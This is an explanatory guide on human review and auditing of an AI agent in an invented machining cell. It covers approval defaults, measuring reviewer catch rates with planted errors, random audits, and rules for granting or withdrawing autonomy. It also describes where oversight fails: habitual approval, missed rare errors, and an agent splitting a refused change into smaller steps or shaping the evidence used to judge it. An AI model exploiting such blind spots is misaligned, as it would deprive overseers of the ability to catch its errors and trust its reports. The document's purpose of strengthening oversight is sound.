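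- **Proceed** if waiting is more dangerous than a mistake. Suppose the bearing on machine 3 is getting rapidly worse and the agent proposes running the spindle 20% slower. An hour at the lower speed costs three housings, or EUR 90, while a failed bearing could destroy a EUR 100,000 spindle. Slowing down is cheaper if the chance of failure in that hour is above 0.09%.

Besanson's objection to proceeding still matters, so the cell should let the agent proceed only with protective changes that are kept small by fixed limits and are easy for staff to reverse. Denying such a change is also a decision, because it leaves the spindle turning at full speed.

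The invented cell's final placement combines the ranking with these defaults:

| Action | Control point | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Feed or speed change, aerospace part | Approval before the part starts | Use the last proven speed for that metal; if there is none, hold the part |
| Job re-sequencing | Approval before setup begins | Keep the present schedule |
| Higher-risk offset (40 a day) | Approval, while the machine keeps cutting | Keep the last approved offset; hold the machine after ten housings |
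| Lower-risk offset (160 a day) | No review beforehand, within fixed and cumulative limits | Does not apply |
| Ordinary spare-part order | No review beforehand, within the weekly budget | Does not apply |
| Spindle-bearing order | Approval | Hold the order and call the storekeeper |
| Slower spindle to protect a machine | Five-minute veto window with an alert | Proceed |
| Restart after a guard trips | The agent has no permission | The operator at the machine decides |

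The supervisors' reviews save about EUR 3,837 a day after labour costs, but before any cost of waiting. Wrong actions still cost the cell about EUR 1,248 a day. Almost half of that comes from wrong feed changes, because the reviewers miss one in five of them.

### Night shifts and batched approvals

Suppose the invented cell adds a night shift with no supervisor and the agent keeps making requests at the same rate. The night shift would add about 137 minutes of reviews to the daily 275. The total of 412 minutes exceeds the 360 available, so the backlog would grow every day, even though the supervisors kept up before.

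The cell could instead run night work that needs few reviews. It could cut familiar housings with fresh tools, on a schedule that a supervisor approved the evening before, and leave the aerospace parts for the day. Requests that can wait would go into a morning queue.

Someone on call could cover the rest, but only for events where waiting until morning would do damage. MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* reports that on ships whose engine rooms run unattended, alarms disrupted 63% of rest periods. Fewer than half the vessels met a benchmark of 30 alarms an hour, which is far looser than the one for control rooms. Lloyd's Register's *Alarm management volume 2* describes the data as about 40 million events from 11 ships and reports that many of the events were nuisance alarms with little operational value. A plant that sends its night technician every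 uncertain offset is likely to cause the same overload and lost rest.

The agent can work on other tasks while a request waits for approval. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes software that allows this by saving the exact request and resuming the original action with the same parameters after approval. But the plant may have changed in the meantime. If the agent proposes at 02:00 to move a job to machine 2 and the supervisor approves at 06:10, machine 2 may have broken down at 04:00. *Faramesh* (2026), a system that controls agents' actions from outside, therefore checks an approved action again against the current state and rules before it can run. The cell needs both the saved request and the second check. It should also stop the agent from building further actions on a proposal that is still pending, or one rejection in the morning could undo half the night's schedule.

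Batching means reviewing several requests together. In the invented cell, reviewing ten re-sequencings one by one takes an hour. If the agent presents them as a single new schedule and the supervisor can check it in 25 minutes, the two shifts together save 70 minutes a day. The supervisor may also notice something in a complete schedule that is hard to see in separate requests, such as one job that the agent has pushed back four times.

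However, batching delays requests. With one batch every eight hours, the average wait is four hours, so batching suits only jobs that start well after the next review. A single approval may also cover nine good changes and one bad one, so the supervisor should be able to reject individual items. The plant should measure the catch rate for batches separately, since a review that takes less than half as long may also find fewer errors.

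## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

The estimated savings in the invented cell depend on supervisors catching 80% of the agent's wrong actions, and the plant can't confirm that rate from the approval log. Of the 40 higher-risk offsets a day, 4% are wrong. A perfect reviewer would approve 96% of them, a reviewer with an 80% catch rate would approve 96.8%, and one with a 40% catch rate would approve 98.4%. The logs would look almost the same, although the reviewer with the 40% catch rate would let through three times as many errors as the one with the 80% rate. To measure the catch rate, the plant has to show reviewers some actions it already knows are wrong.

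### What inspectors miss

Factories have far more data on people who inspect parts than on people who review an agent's proposals. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues, 2017) reports that most inspection tasks have error rates of 20% to 30%, a figure that dates back to 1975. Only very simple accept-or-reject decisions have error rates as low as one in 1,000. Inspectors miss defects much more often than they reject good parts.

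*Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (See, 2015) found a different balance between catching defects and rejecting good parts. At US nuclear weapons sites, 82 inspectors examined 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly above the industry average of 80%, but also 35% of the good ones. Inspecting the parts they felt unsure about a second time didn't effectively improve accuracy. If the supervisors in the invented cell rejected 35% of good re-sequencings instead of 5%, at a cost of EUR 40 each, the break-even error rate would rise from 0.67% to about 1.6%.

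An average catch rate can also hide large differences between kinds of error. In preliminary slides on inspecting foil tabs, See reported accuracy from about 10% for some defects to 90% for others. A supervisor in the cell might catch nearly every order with a missing quantity but miss nearly every offset entered for the wrong tool. The plant therefore needs a separate catch rate for each kind of error.

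The time available also affects how many errors reviewers catch. In *Evaluation of expert skills in refinery patrol inspection*, experts had two minutes to inspect a simulated refinery and couldn't hear, smell or touch the equipment. They found only about 19–41% of the defects, compared with 50–90% in earlier inspection studies. A supervisor reviewing an offset on a screen works under similar restrictions.

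Choosing better reviewers in advance is difficult. See and colleagues describe seven studies with more than 1,000 airport security officers, whose ability to find threats varied widely. No test of eyesight, reasoning or visual search explained more than 4% of that variation.

### When errors are rare

People miss targets more often when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of searches containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

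*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people distinguished them from other objects about as well as before but were more reluctant to report one. Professionals were affected about as much as novices. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so the published average may be too high.

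Improving a plant's automatic checks could therefore make supervisors less likely to catch the errors that remain. In the invented cell, checks that stopped half the wrong feed changes would reduce the share of errors among the feed changes supervisors see from 3% to about 1.5%. Escalating only the riskiest offsets has the opposite effect, because it raises the share of errors among the offsets they see from 1% to 4%. Nobody knows how large either effect would be for proposals, since the experiments used letters, X-rays and images of luggage.

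The mathematical model in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) predicts that people who know how accurate an AI is will check its work less as it improves, so over some range the share of errors that escape doesn't fall. It also predicts that making the output easier to verify would reduce both the escaped errors and the time spent.

### Checking what a machine has flagged

Electronics factories have long asked people to check a machine's judgement. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a camera system inspects the solder joints on each circuit board and sends suspect boards to an operator, who finds that many of them are fine. Siemens, which sells software to filter out false alarms, says that up to 95% of alarms are false and that operators have a 30% chance of missing a real error. At those rates, 100 flagged boards would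 include five defective ones, and the operator would pass one or two of them.

A second check may not find those boards. On the line in *Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning* (2023), one operator labels each flagged pin good or bad, and another examines the bad ones under a microscope. This keeps good boards from being scrapped, but the second operator never sees a defective pin that the first one labelled good. A plant has the same gap if an engineer double-checks only the proposals that a supervisor rejected.

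Flags also draw reviewers' attention away from everything else. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot-mounted camera installed at a Turkish factory that makes cooker hoods. Its defect detector was about 85% accurate. Most of its errors were false alarms, and the researchers accepted that accuracy because an operator verifies every flag. The time per hood fell from 82 to 61 seconds, the station needed one operator instead of three, and the operators reported less mental strain. They also looked at the hood 82% less often. That helps if the camera finds every defect, but an operator who looks only where the camera points can't catch the defects it misses. None of these measures shows how many defects the operators overlooked.

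### Explanations and misplaced trust

The best factory evidence on AI explanations comes from an experiment at a Siemens plant in Zug, Switzerland, in June and July 2021. For *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues asked factory workers to judge 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, within 35 minutes. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board and an AI quality score from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap marking where the AI suspected a defect.

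| Result for 48 workers | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Defective boards detected | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Wrong AI judgements overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Correct AI judgements followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Typical time per image | 5.0 seconds | 4.9 seconds |

The AI alone detected 92.9% of the defects, and workers who saw only its score did worse than if they had always followed it. Adding the heatmap removed that disadvantage without taking extra time. But the conditions were favourable, since 14% of the boards were defective, far more than on a normal shift. The researchers also excluded two workers who approved every board, although a plant would need to know if its reviewers did this.

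They then repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists and a less accurate AI. Heatmaps raised overall accuracy again, mainly because the radiologists followed more of the AI's correct judgements. But they overruled only 50.8% of its wrong ones, compared with 57.7% without heatmaps. Part of the difference between the two experiments may be that factory workers could compare the marked spot with a picture of a good board, while radiologists had no such reference.

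More recent studies of other tasks also give mixed results. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers of court cases caught most, but not all, of the AI's wrong recommendations, and generally did better than unassisted people or the AI alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could have been due to chance.

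An explanation is therefore most useful to a reviewer who can check it against something else. In the invented cell, the supervisor could check the explanation for an offset against a bore measurement from a hand-held gauge. A fluent paragraph about why the offset is necessary provides no independent evidence, and it may be just as fluent when the offset is wrong.

### Approval by reflex

The largest measurements of people approving an agent's actions come from software work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approved 97% of requests to carry out individual actions. Most of the requests were probably safe, so the high rate alone doesn't show that users were careless.

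Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one approval request to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it never ran anything dangerous. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic reported these results while explaining why it had made that check the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful.

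The results also show that a reviewer may add little after an automatic check. The check missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught only six of those, or about 5%. Errors that software misses may also be hard for people to spot. The invented cell should therefore measure its reviewers' catch rate on actions that have already passed its limits and consistency rules.

Experience with an agent may also reduce scrutiny. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on the code fell by 22%. The approval rate for code written by people fell over the same months. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the change, but the researchers did not measure code quality directly.

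Review times are hard to interpret. In the same study, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because requests waited longer, not because people read more carefully. Active reading time would be a better measure, but a short reading time doesn't prove carelessness. Senoner's workers needed only five seconds to judge a board, while nobody could check a new schedule for four machines that quickly.

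*Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Manufacturing Today's *The human in the loop is not a governance model* says approval in factories can become "ceremonial" after hundreds of accurate recommendations. A plant shouldn't give an agent more authority just because supervisors nearly always agree with it.

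### What an approval request should contain

A bare question such as "Allow this action?" leaves people guessing, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Showing the raw command may not help much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with software agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

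A request in the invented cell should describe the effect on the machine and the part:

| Part of the request | Example for a higher-risk offset | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed change | Tool 7 on machine 2: make the next bores 0.01 mm smaller | Wrong tool or wrong direction |
| Evidence | The last five bores, with one checked by hand gauge | A correction the measurements don't support |
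| Failed check | Spindle load is 48%, and the normal range is 38–42% | A cause that an offset won't fix |
| Consequence of waiting | The machine keeps the old offset and stops after ten housings, in 40 minutes | False urgency |
| Way to reverse it | One button restores the old offset, but finished housings stay as they are | A permanent change that looks routine |

The order matters as well. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which covers the software that runs an agent and its tools, recommends showing the system's own warning before anything the agent wrote, because a calm explanation can accompany a dangerous command. In the cell, the failed check would go at the top, so the supervisor would see the spindle load before the agent's reason for the offset. The list of failed checks that MAKA sends to an engineer serves the same purpose.

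*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* also recommends that the software never answer a request by itself. If a deadline passes and the spindle slows down as planned, the log should record a timeout, because recording an approval would make it look as if the supervisor had agreed. The paper suggests that people be able to refuse a request, but not approve it, from a notification on a locked phone. A supervisor on the floor could then stop a bad offset immediately but would have to open the full request to approve an offset.

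*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends showing whether an action can be undone. One person interviewed for the study refused several requests, and the agent then tried another approach. The cell's software should record what the supervisor refused and why, so that the agent can't request the same change in smaller steps.

Grouping related actions may also prompt closer reading. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some users may have wanted a different plan, so the higher rate doesn't show that they found more errors.

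### Judging first, rotation and manual skill

A reviewer who sees the agent's answer first may look for reasons to agree with it. One remedy is to ask reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the answer. In the hypothetical cell, the screen could show the recent bore measurements and ask whether the next bore should be larger, smaller or unchanged. A supervisor who answers "smaller" would immediately notice a proposal to make it larger.

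The evidence suggests that this approach can limit over-reliance on the AI but can also lower accuracy. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, some people answered parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers. They showed no sign of relying on it too much, but when the AI was right, their accuracy was 25 percentage points lower than that of people who saw its two candidate answers. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found a similar trade-off among people checking facts. They trusted the AI too much when they saw its full output, while seeing only search results neither misled nor helped them. The cell could ask for the supervisor's judgement before showing the agent's answer on feed changes, where errors cost the most, and show the answer immediately for most offsets. The supervisor also needs independent evidence, because judging first doesn't help if they read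 the same wrong alloy in the job record.

Rotation limits fatigue and habit. See and colleagues cite a recommended maximum of two hours of continuous visual inspection. The three-hour review block in the invented cell exceeds that, but the supervisors could split it into two 90-minute blocks if the cell also splits its risky work. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and investigating long runs of approvals. A supervisor in the cell with an 80% catch rate would approve 100 higher-risk offsets in a row about 4% of the time, compared with about 20% for a supervisor with a 40% catch rate. A long run is therefore a reason to test the reviewer, but it doesn't prove there is a problem.

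Reviewers can also lose the skills they need to recognise a bad proposal. The American and Australian cybersecurity agencies warn of this, but a 35-minute experiment such as Senoner's can't show what happens over years. In the cooker hood factory, operators felt almost as capable with the AI as without it (4.95 compared with 5.13), but these ratings don't measure their skill. In the cell, each supervisor could prepare one schedule a week by hand and compare it with the agent's. This maintains the skill, and the comparison may reveal errors by either of them.

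### Planting known errors

The most direct test is to plant an error and see whether the reviewer stops it. Airports already test baggage screeners this way. Software adds the image of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener the image was planted once they respond. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard receive more training.

Planted errors may improve detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for rare letters among similar shapes. In one experiment with 32 participants, adding 50 planted targets to 150 ordinary searches raised detection of the real ones from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. The planted targets seemed to work by making targets appear more common. In another experiment, they did not improve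 detection of a kind of target that was never planted. If the cell planted only oversized offsets, its supervisors might get no better at spotting the wrong tool number.

One in four searches contained a planted target, which would be far too many for a factory, so any benefit in a factory may be smaller. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also provides evidence against the method, as it found that inserted test cases did not improve detection over having two people examine each image. But a second reviewer is expensive and helps only if the two make different mistakes. Two independent reviewers who each caught 40% of errors would together catch 64%.

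The test must not endanger production. Anthropic's method is a good model because only the displayed text was dangerous. The invented cell could proceed as follows:

1. Collect real errors of several kinds that passed the automatic checks, and turn them into test requests.
2. Mark each test request in a way that supervisors can't see, and have the software discard it whatever they answer. Try this first with no part in the machine, and keep the fixed limits switched on.
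3. Keep test requests out of the schedule, the stock records and the data used to calibrate the agent.
4. Tell supervisors that tests take place, but not when. Reveal each one as soon as they answer, before anyone moves a casting or calls a technician.
5. Stop testing during breakdowns, and never plant a request that involves a guard or another safety function.

One planted offset a day would add about two minutes of daily review and give 50 results in ten weeks. If supervisors caught 40 of the 50, the true catch rate would probably be between 67% and 89%; if they caught 20, between 28% and 54%. These ranges are narrow enough to distinguish good reviewing from poor, but 25 tests each would be too few to compare two supervisors. The plant should also examine the real proposals that supervisors reject, because a supervisor who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

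Feed changes are too infrequent for this. With one test a week, 50 results would take a year. A separate session would be quicker. In *Comparing visual inspection methods for parenteral products in hospital pharmacy*, for example, three operators inspected 16 vials, some containing known defects such as glass particles or fibres. The supervisors could review 30 past feed changes in a few sittings away from the line. They would know they were being tested, so they would probably do better than in their everyday work.

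### If reviewers catch only 40%

Suppose the tests in the invented cell show a catch rate of 40%. The break-even error rate for every action then doubles:

| Action (all figures invented) | Estimated error rate | Break-even at 80% catch rate | Break-even at 40% | Net result per day at 80% | Net result per day at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed or speed change | 3% | 0.094% | 0.19% | EUR 2,325 saved | EUR 1,125 saved |
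| Job re-sequencing | 5% | 0.5% | 1% | EUR 1,080 saved | EUR 480 saved |
| Higher-risk offset | 4% | 0.625% | 1.25% | EUR 432 saved | EUR 176 saved |
| All 200 offsets | 1% | 0.625% | 1.25% | EUR 240 saved | EUR 80 lost |
| Spare-part order | 2% | 1.25% | 2.5% | EUR 18 saved | EUR 6 lost |

The first three reviews still save money, but their combined saving falls from EUR 3,837 to EUR 1,781 a day. Wrong actions that get through now cost EUR 3,304 a day, up from EUR 1,248.

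Paradoxically, the formula recommends fewer reviews when the reviewers are worse. If the catch rate fell to 10%, the break-even error rate for offsets would be 5%, and the cell would stop reviewing even the higher-risk ones. The queue would get shorter and labour costs would fall, but every wrong offset would go through. The arithmetic is correct, but it only compares the present review with no review, and the plant has other options.

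One option is to improve the review. Returning the catch rate to 80% would be worth about EUR 2,056 a day, which would justify spending a good deal on better requests and training. If that fails, a tighter limit may prevent more losses than the reviewer does. A rule that stopped half the wrong feed changes and no correct ones would prevent EUR 1,500 of losses a day, compared with EUR 1,200 for a supervisor who catches 40% of the wrong changes.

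The cell could also give the agent a smaller role. Suppose an operator can measure a bore and choose the offset in three minutes, and is right 99% of the time. For a higher-risk offset, the operator's time and remaining errors cost EUR 7. Supervisor review of the agent's proposal costs EUR 5.20 at a catch rate of 80%, but EUR 11.60 at 40%. At the lower catch rate, it is cheaper for operators to set the 40 higher-risk offsets themselves and leave the other 160 to the agent. This takes 40 more minutes of staff time a day than reviewing the agent's proposals, but it keeps the operators in practice.

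## Auditing unreviewed actions and changing the thresholds

In the hypothetical cell, 160 offsets a day go through without review. If their error rate rose from 0.25% to 2%, the supervisors wouldn't notice. To catch such a change, the plant needs an audit sample, a random selection of unreviewed actions that someone checks afterwards.

### Why the sample has to be random

The plant learns what happens to the 40 higher-risk offsets it reviews each day, but it would learn nothing about the rest by reviewing more higher-risk ones. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* that if people check mainly the cases that look doubtful, the average of their findings can stay wrong however many cases they check. They correct for this by giving every case a known chance of being checked and weighting each checked case by the inverse of that chance.

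Suppose that over 60 working days the invented cell measures the result of all 2,400 higher-risk offsets and finds 96 wrong. It also audits 480 of the 9,600 lower-risk offsets, or one in 20, and finds one wrong. Pooling the two gives 97 errors in 2,880 checks, or 3.4%. Weighting each audited offset by 20 gives an estimated 116 errors in 12,000 offsets, or just under 1%. This estimate is rough because a second audited error would have added another 20.

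Some actions can have a higher chance of being audited than others. Ao and colleagues studied a customer service setting where a language model scores every case and people check some of the scores. In simulations, checking more often where the model was least reliable cut the total cost by about half compared with checking evenly. The cell could audit one in five offsets on a recently introduced metal and one in 40 on a familiar one, as long as the log records each offset's chance of selection.

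*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes the same problem in records labelled by an AI model. People commonly check only the records the model flagged, which exposes false alarms but not misses. For one model's labels of LinkedIn postings, misses accounted for 91% of the bias. The paper recommends reading every flagged record, every record where another data field contradicts the model, and a random sample of the rest. In the cell, an assembly worker's complaint about a tight fit would count as contradicting an unreviewed offset, so that offset would be audited.

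Even a random audit covers only what the agent has done. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) points out that if an agent never encounters a situation, collecting more of its logs can't fill that gap in the evidence. Two years of audits on aluminium housings provide little evidence of how the agent would handle titanium, so the plant would need trials on test pieces.

### Auditing the 160 offsets

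Reviewing the lower-risk offsets would pay if more than 0.625% of them were wrong. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below that, the cell needs about 480 checks with no errors, because

(1 − 0.00625)^480 ≈ 0.05

At eight checks a day, this takes 60 working days. But if the true rate is 0.25%, a run of 480 contains at least one error about 70% of the time, so an agent that deserves to pass will usually fail. A larger sample that allows a few errors gives the same confidence and is fairer:

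| Errors allowed | Checks needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.25% | Working days at 8 a day | Working days at 32 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 480 | 30% | 60 | 15 |
| 2 | 1,010 | 54% | 127 | 32 |
| 4 | 1,470 | 69% | 184 | 46 |
| 6 | 1,900 | 80% | 238 | 60 |

At 32 checks a day, the cell can finish the last of these tests in 60 days. If an operator needs two minutes to measure each bore with a hand gauge, the audit costs EUR 64 a day, whereas the cell would lose EUR 192 a day by reviewing all 160 offsets. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) suggests funding this kind of checking with a percentage of the savings from automation.

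The plant has to fix the sample size in advance. If staff check the results every evening and stop sampling as soon as the results look good, the chance of passing a bad agent rises above 5%. Ao and colleagues use confidence limits that stay valid no matter when sampling stops, which would suit a plant that wants to check results daily.

Software should draw the sample after the agent has acted, taking eight offsets from each machine so that every machine is audited. When an audit finds a wrong offset, staff should also measure the other housings cut with that tool since its last good check.

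The same calculation rules out letting the agent change feeds and speeds on aerospace parts without review on the strength of its track record. The break-even error rate for these changes is 0.094%, so the cell would need about 3,200 checks without an error. At five changes a day, that would take more than two and a half years.

### Switching rules from acceptance sampling

Factories have long adjusted the amount of checking to a supplier's record. In acceptance sampling, an inspector checks a random sample from each batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch on the result. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), known as MIL-STD-105E, starts with normal inspection and changes it under fixed rules:

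| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Inspectors reject two out of five or fewer consecutive batches |
| Tightened to normal | Five consecutive batches pass |
| Normal to reduced | Ten consecutive batches pass with few defects in total, production is steady, and reduced inspection is considered desirable |
| Reduced to normal | A batch fails, or production becomes irregular |
| Stop accepting batches | Five batches fail under tightened inspection |

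The department cancelled the standard in 2008 and referred buyers to ANSI/ASQ Z1.4 or MIL-STD-1916, according to an editor's note to Yeung (2004), *MIL-STD-105E Sample Size*. ANSI/ASQ Z1.4 has much the same switching rules. The international standard, ISO 2859-1, replaces the ten good batches with a running score that must reach 30, according to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*. The third edition of ISO 2859-1, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), adds a further step in which inspectors skip randomly chosen batches from qualified producers.

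These standards also cover operations, maintenance work and records, so a plant can treat a day's offsets as a batch. ISO requires separate treatment for each producer and production process. For an agent, that suggests a separate record for each class of action and each version of the model.

The hypothetical cell would have to set the standards' acceptable quality level well below its break-even error rate of 0.625%. The sampling plans accept most batches whose defect rate is at the acceptable quality level, so a level of 0.625% would usually let through an agent with that error rate.

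A short clean run can also be luck. If a fault has raised the error rate to 2% and the cell checks eight offsets a day, the chance of five clean days in a row is still about 45%. *MIL-STD-1916* guards against this by requiring the producer to correct the cause as well as complete the clean run before tightened inspection ends.

Continuous sampling plans don't need batches. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes one by H. F. Dodge, in which the inspector checks every unit until a set number in a row are good, then checks only a fraction, and returns to full checking after a single defect. Like Baudin's rule of full inspection after any defect, this plan is too sensitive for an agent that makes occasional errors. If the cell required 480 good offsets in a row and then checked one in 20, an agent with a steady 0.25% error rate would return to full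 checking about every 50 days and stay there for about six days each time.

### Giving an agent more freedom and taking it back

Recent proposals for AI agents make autonomy harder to gain than to lose. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) require both evidence and a person's recorded approval before an agent gains autonomy in a particular skill, but withdraw it automatically when quality drops. *Making Agents More Consistent* likewise requires no authorisation to reduce autonomy. The reasoning is that a needless reduction takes up some staff time, while a late one can ruin parts.

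Weber and Taneja also require the correction rate to be lower than it was three periods earlier. This requirement suits a beginner, but an agent whose error rate is already low and steady would fail it about half the time by chance. Their small pilot tested the quality of written advice, so it doesn't show how well the promotion rules work.

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents used in production on Microsoft's cloud network. They gain authority after sustained good results on measures such as success rate, automatic reversals and human overrides. If failures in one category of incident exceed a limit, the agents lose authority for that category only. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can fall back to giving advice. The agents resolved more than 90% of well-understood incidents without a person and took unnecessary action in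 fewer than 5% of cases. However, all of their actions had to be reversible, and some manufacturing actions, such as cutting metal, are not.

The invented cell could use these rules for its lower-risk offsets:

| Stage | What staff check | Conditions for more freedom | Conditions for less freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Operators enter every offset | Cause corrected and owner approves | Does not apply |
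| Tightened | The bore after each of the 160 offsets | Cause corrected, then at most six errors in 1,920 offsets (12 days), and owner approves | The agent fails that test twice |
| Normal | 32 offsets a day | At most six errors in 1,920 audits (60 days), steady production, and owner approves | Three errors in five days |
| Reduced | 8 offsets a day | Does not apply | Two errors in 20 days |

Under normal auditing, three errors would turn up in fewer than 1% of five-day periods if the true error rate were 0.25%, and in about 62% if it were 2%. Tightened checking takes operators 320 minutes a day, which is manageable for 12 days but not for a year.

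Reduced auditing saves EUR 48 a day, but it delays the discovery of a problem. If the error rate jumped to 2%, the cell would lose an extra EUR 1,120 a day. Normal auditing would trigger tighter checks after about five days and reduced auditing after about 13, so each jump would cost nearly EUR 9,000 more under reduced auditing. Reduced auditing therefore saves money overall only if such jumps happen less often than about once every nine months. A cell that often changes inserts or alloys should probably stay at 32 checks a day.

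Outcomes take time to measure, so the plant also needs a faster trigger. In *Establishing Governance Frameworks for Agentic AI in Industrial Operations*, a guide from the software company HiveMQ, Manditereza suggests restricting an agent to monitoring if it makes adjustments far more often than usual. If the hypothetical agent requested 300 offsets in a day instead of the usual 200, software could suspend it before anyone knew whether the offsets were wrong.

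An agent's record of success should not remove the outer limits on its authority. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, argue that giving an agent more authority for good performance is secure only under a ceiling that performance can't raise. They also warn that an agent often produces the evidence used to judge it, such as its own task history. In the cell, good audit results could reduce the number of checks, but the 0.01 mm limit on small offsets and the ban on restarts would stay. The audits would count only measurements the agent can't alter.

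Changing the review threshold requires similar care. Suppose the cell's daily reviews were cut from 40 offsets to 30. The average error rate of the 40 is 4%, but the decision depends on the error rate of the ten that would no longer be reviewed. Supervisors already review these ten, so 60 days of records contain 600 outcomes for them. If 1% were wrong, reviewing them would still be worthwhile.

### Reading the control charts

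A control chart plots a measure over time between limits that ordinary variation rarely crosses, usually three standard deviations either side of the average. For a share such as the escalation rate, the limits are

average ± 3 × √(average × (1 − average) ÷ number of actions)

The cell escalates 20% of its 1,000 weekly offsets, so the limits are about 16% and 24%. The formula assumes that actions are independent, but offsets on the same tool are not, so the cell should check these limits against how much its escalation rate has varied in past weeks.

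Crossing a limit shows that something has changed but not whether the change is good or bad:

| Pattern | Harmless explanation | Worrying explanation | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate falls | The agent has learned, or the work is easier | The agent is overconfident | See whether audits find more errors |
| Escalation rate rises | New materials bring more doubtful cases | The score no longer separates risky actions from safe ones | Compare error rates in escalated and unreviewed actions |
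| Override rate falls | The agent proposes fewer bad actions | Supervisors approve by habit | Plant known errors |
| Override rate rises | The customer has tightened a tolerance | The agent has got worse | Run old cases with known answers again |
| Resolution time falls | Requests are clearer | Supervisors read less | Measure reading time and catch rate |
| Resolution time rises | Supervisors read more carefully | Requests wait in a longer queue | Record waiting and reading separately |
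| Calibration error rises | A few unlucky results | Tools, materials or the model have changed | Compare expected and audited errors over a longer period |

According to Panigrahi, an escalation rate that stays flat as volume grows is a sign that the model isn't learning to recognise routine cases. That may be true of an agent that learns from its work, but many agents change only when the supplier updates them, so a plant should expect their escalation rate to stay flat if the mix of work is steady.

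Some charts, such as the one for the override rate, react too slowly to be a safeguard. The override rate is the share of escalated proposals that supervisors reject or change. If the cell's supervisors catch 80% of errors and wrongly reject nothing, they override about 3.2% of higher-risk offsets, or six a week. A week without overrides wouldn't fall below the chart's lower limit, because that limit is below zero. If the supervisors' catch rate halved, the cell would need about three months of data to see the drop clearly on the chart, but planted errors would reveal it sooner.

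Calibration is easier to chart by comparing the number of errors predicted with the number found. If a well-calibrated risk score predicts about five errors in 1,920 audits, the probability that operators will find 12 or more is below 1%.

### Events that reset earned freedom

A good record describes a specific agent doing specific work under specific conditions. Zhang and Zhang list changes that can make a permission out of date, including a new model, a new tool, delegation to another agent, and a move to a more consequential phase of a task. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, adds that an agent's authority may need to shrink even when the agent hasn't changed. Shajari's example is a trading agent that was tested in calm markets and then faces a severe disruption. An agent in a machine shop would face an equivalent change if it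 had to work with an unfamiliar alloy.

Resetting everything after every event would be wasteful, so the response should cover only what the event puts in doubt:

| Event | Record it puts in doubt | Response in the invented cell |
|---|---|---|
| Model or instruction update | All of the agent's actions | Run past cases again, then tightened checks |
| New software tool or permission | Actions that use it | New risk rating, starting with approval |
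| New alloy, part or type of insert | Offsets for that work | Review until staff have enough outcomes |
| Replaced probe or changed limits | Actions on that machine | Test the checks, then tightened checks |
| Near miss | The class of action involved | Tightened checks until staff correct the cause |
| New supervisor or shift pattern | The catch rate | Test the reviewers again |

A near miss is an error that only luck or an unplanned check kept from causing a loss. It belongs on the list because the manufacturer can learn from it without first suffering the loss.

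Frequent model updates can prevent an agent from qualifying for less oversight. If a supplier changed the model every 20 working days, the agent would never complete the 60-day test for reduced auditing. The plant could negotiate a fixed version and accept updates twice a year. It could also run a new version on several thousand past cases overnight, but those cases come from the old version's work and may not include situations that the new version creates.

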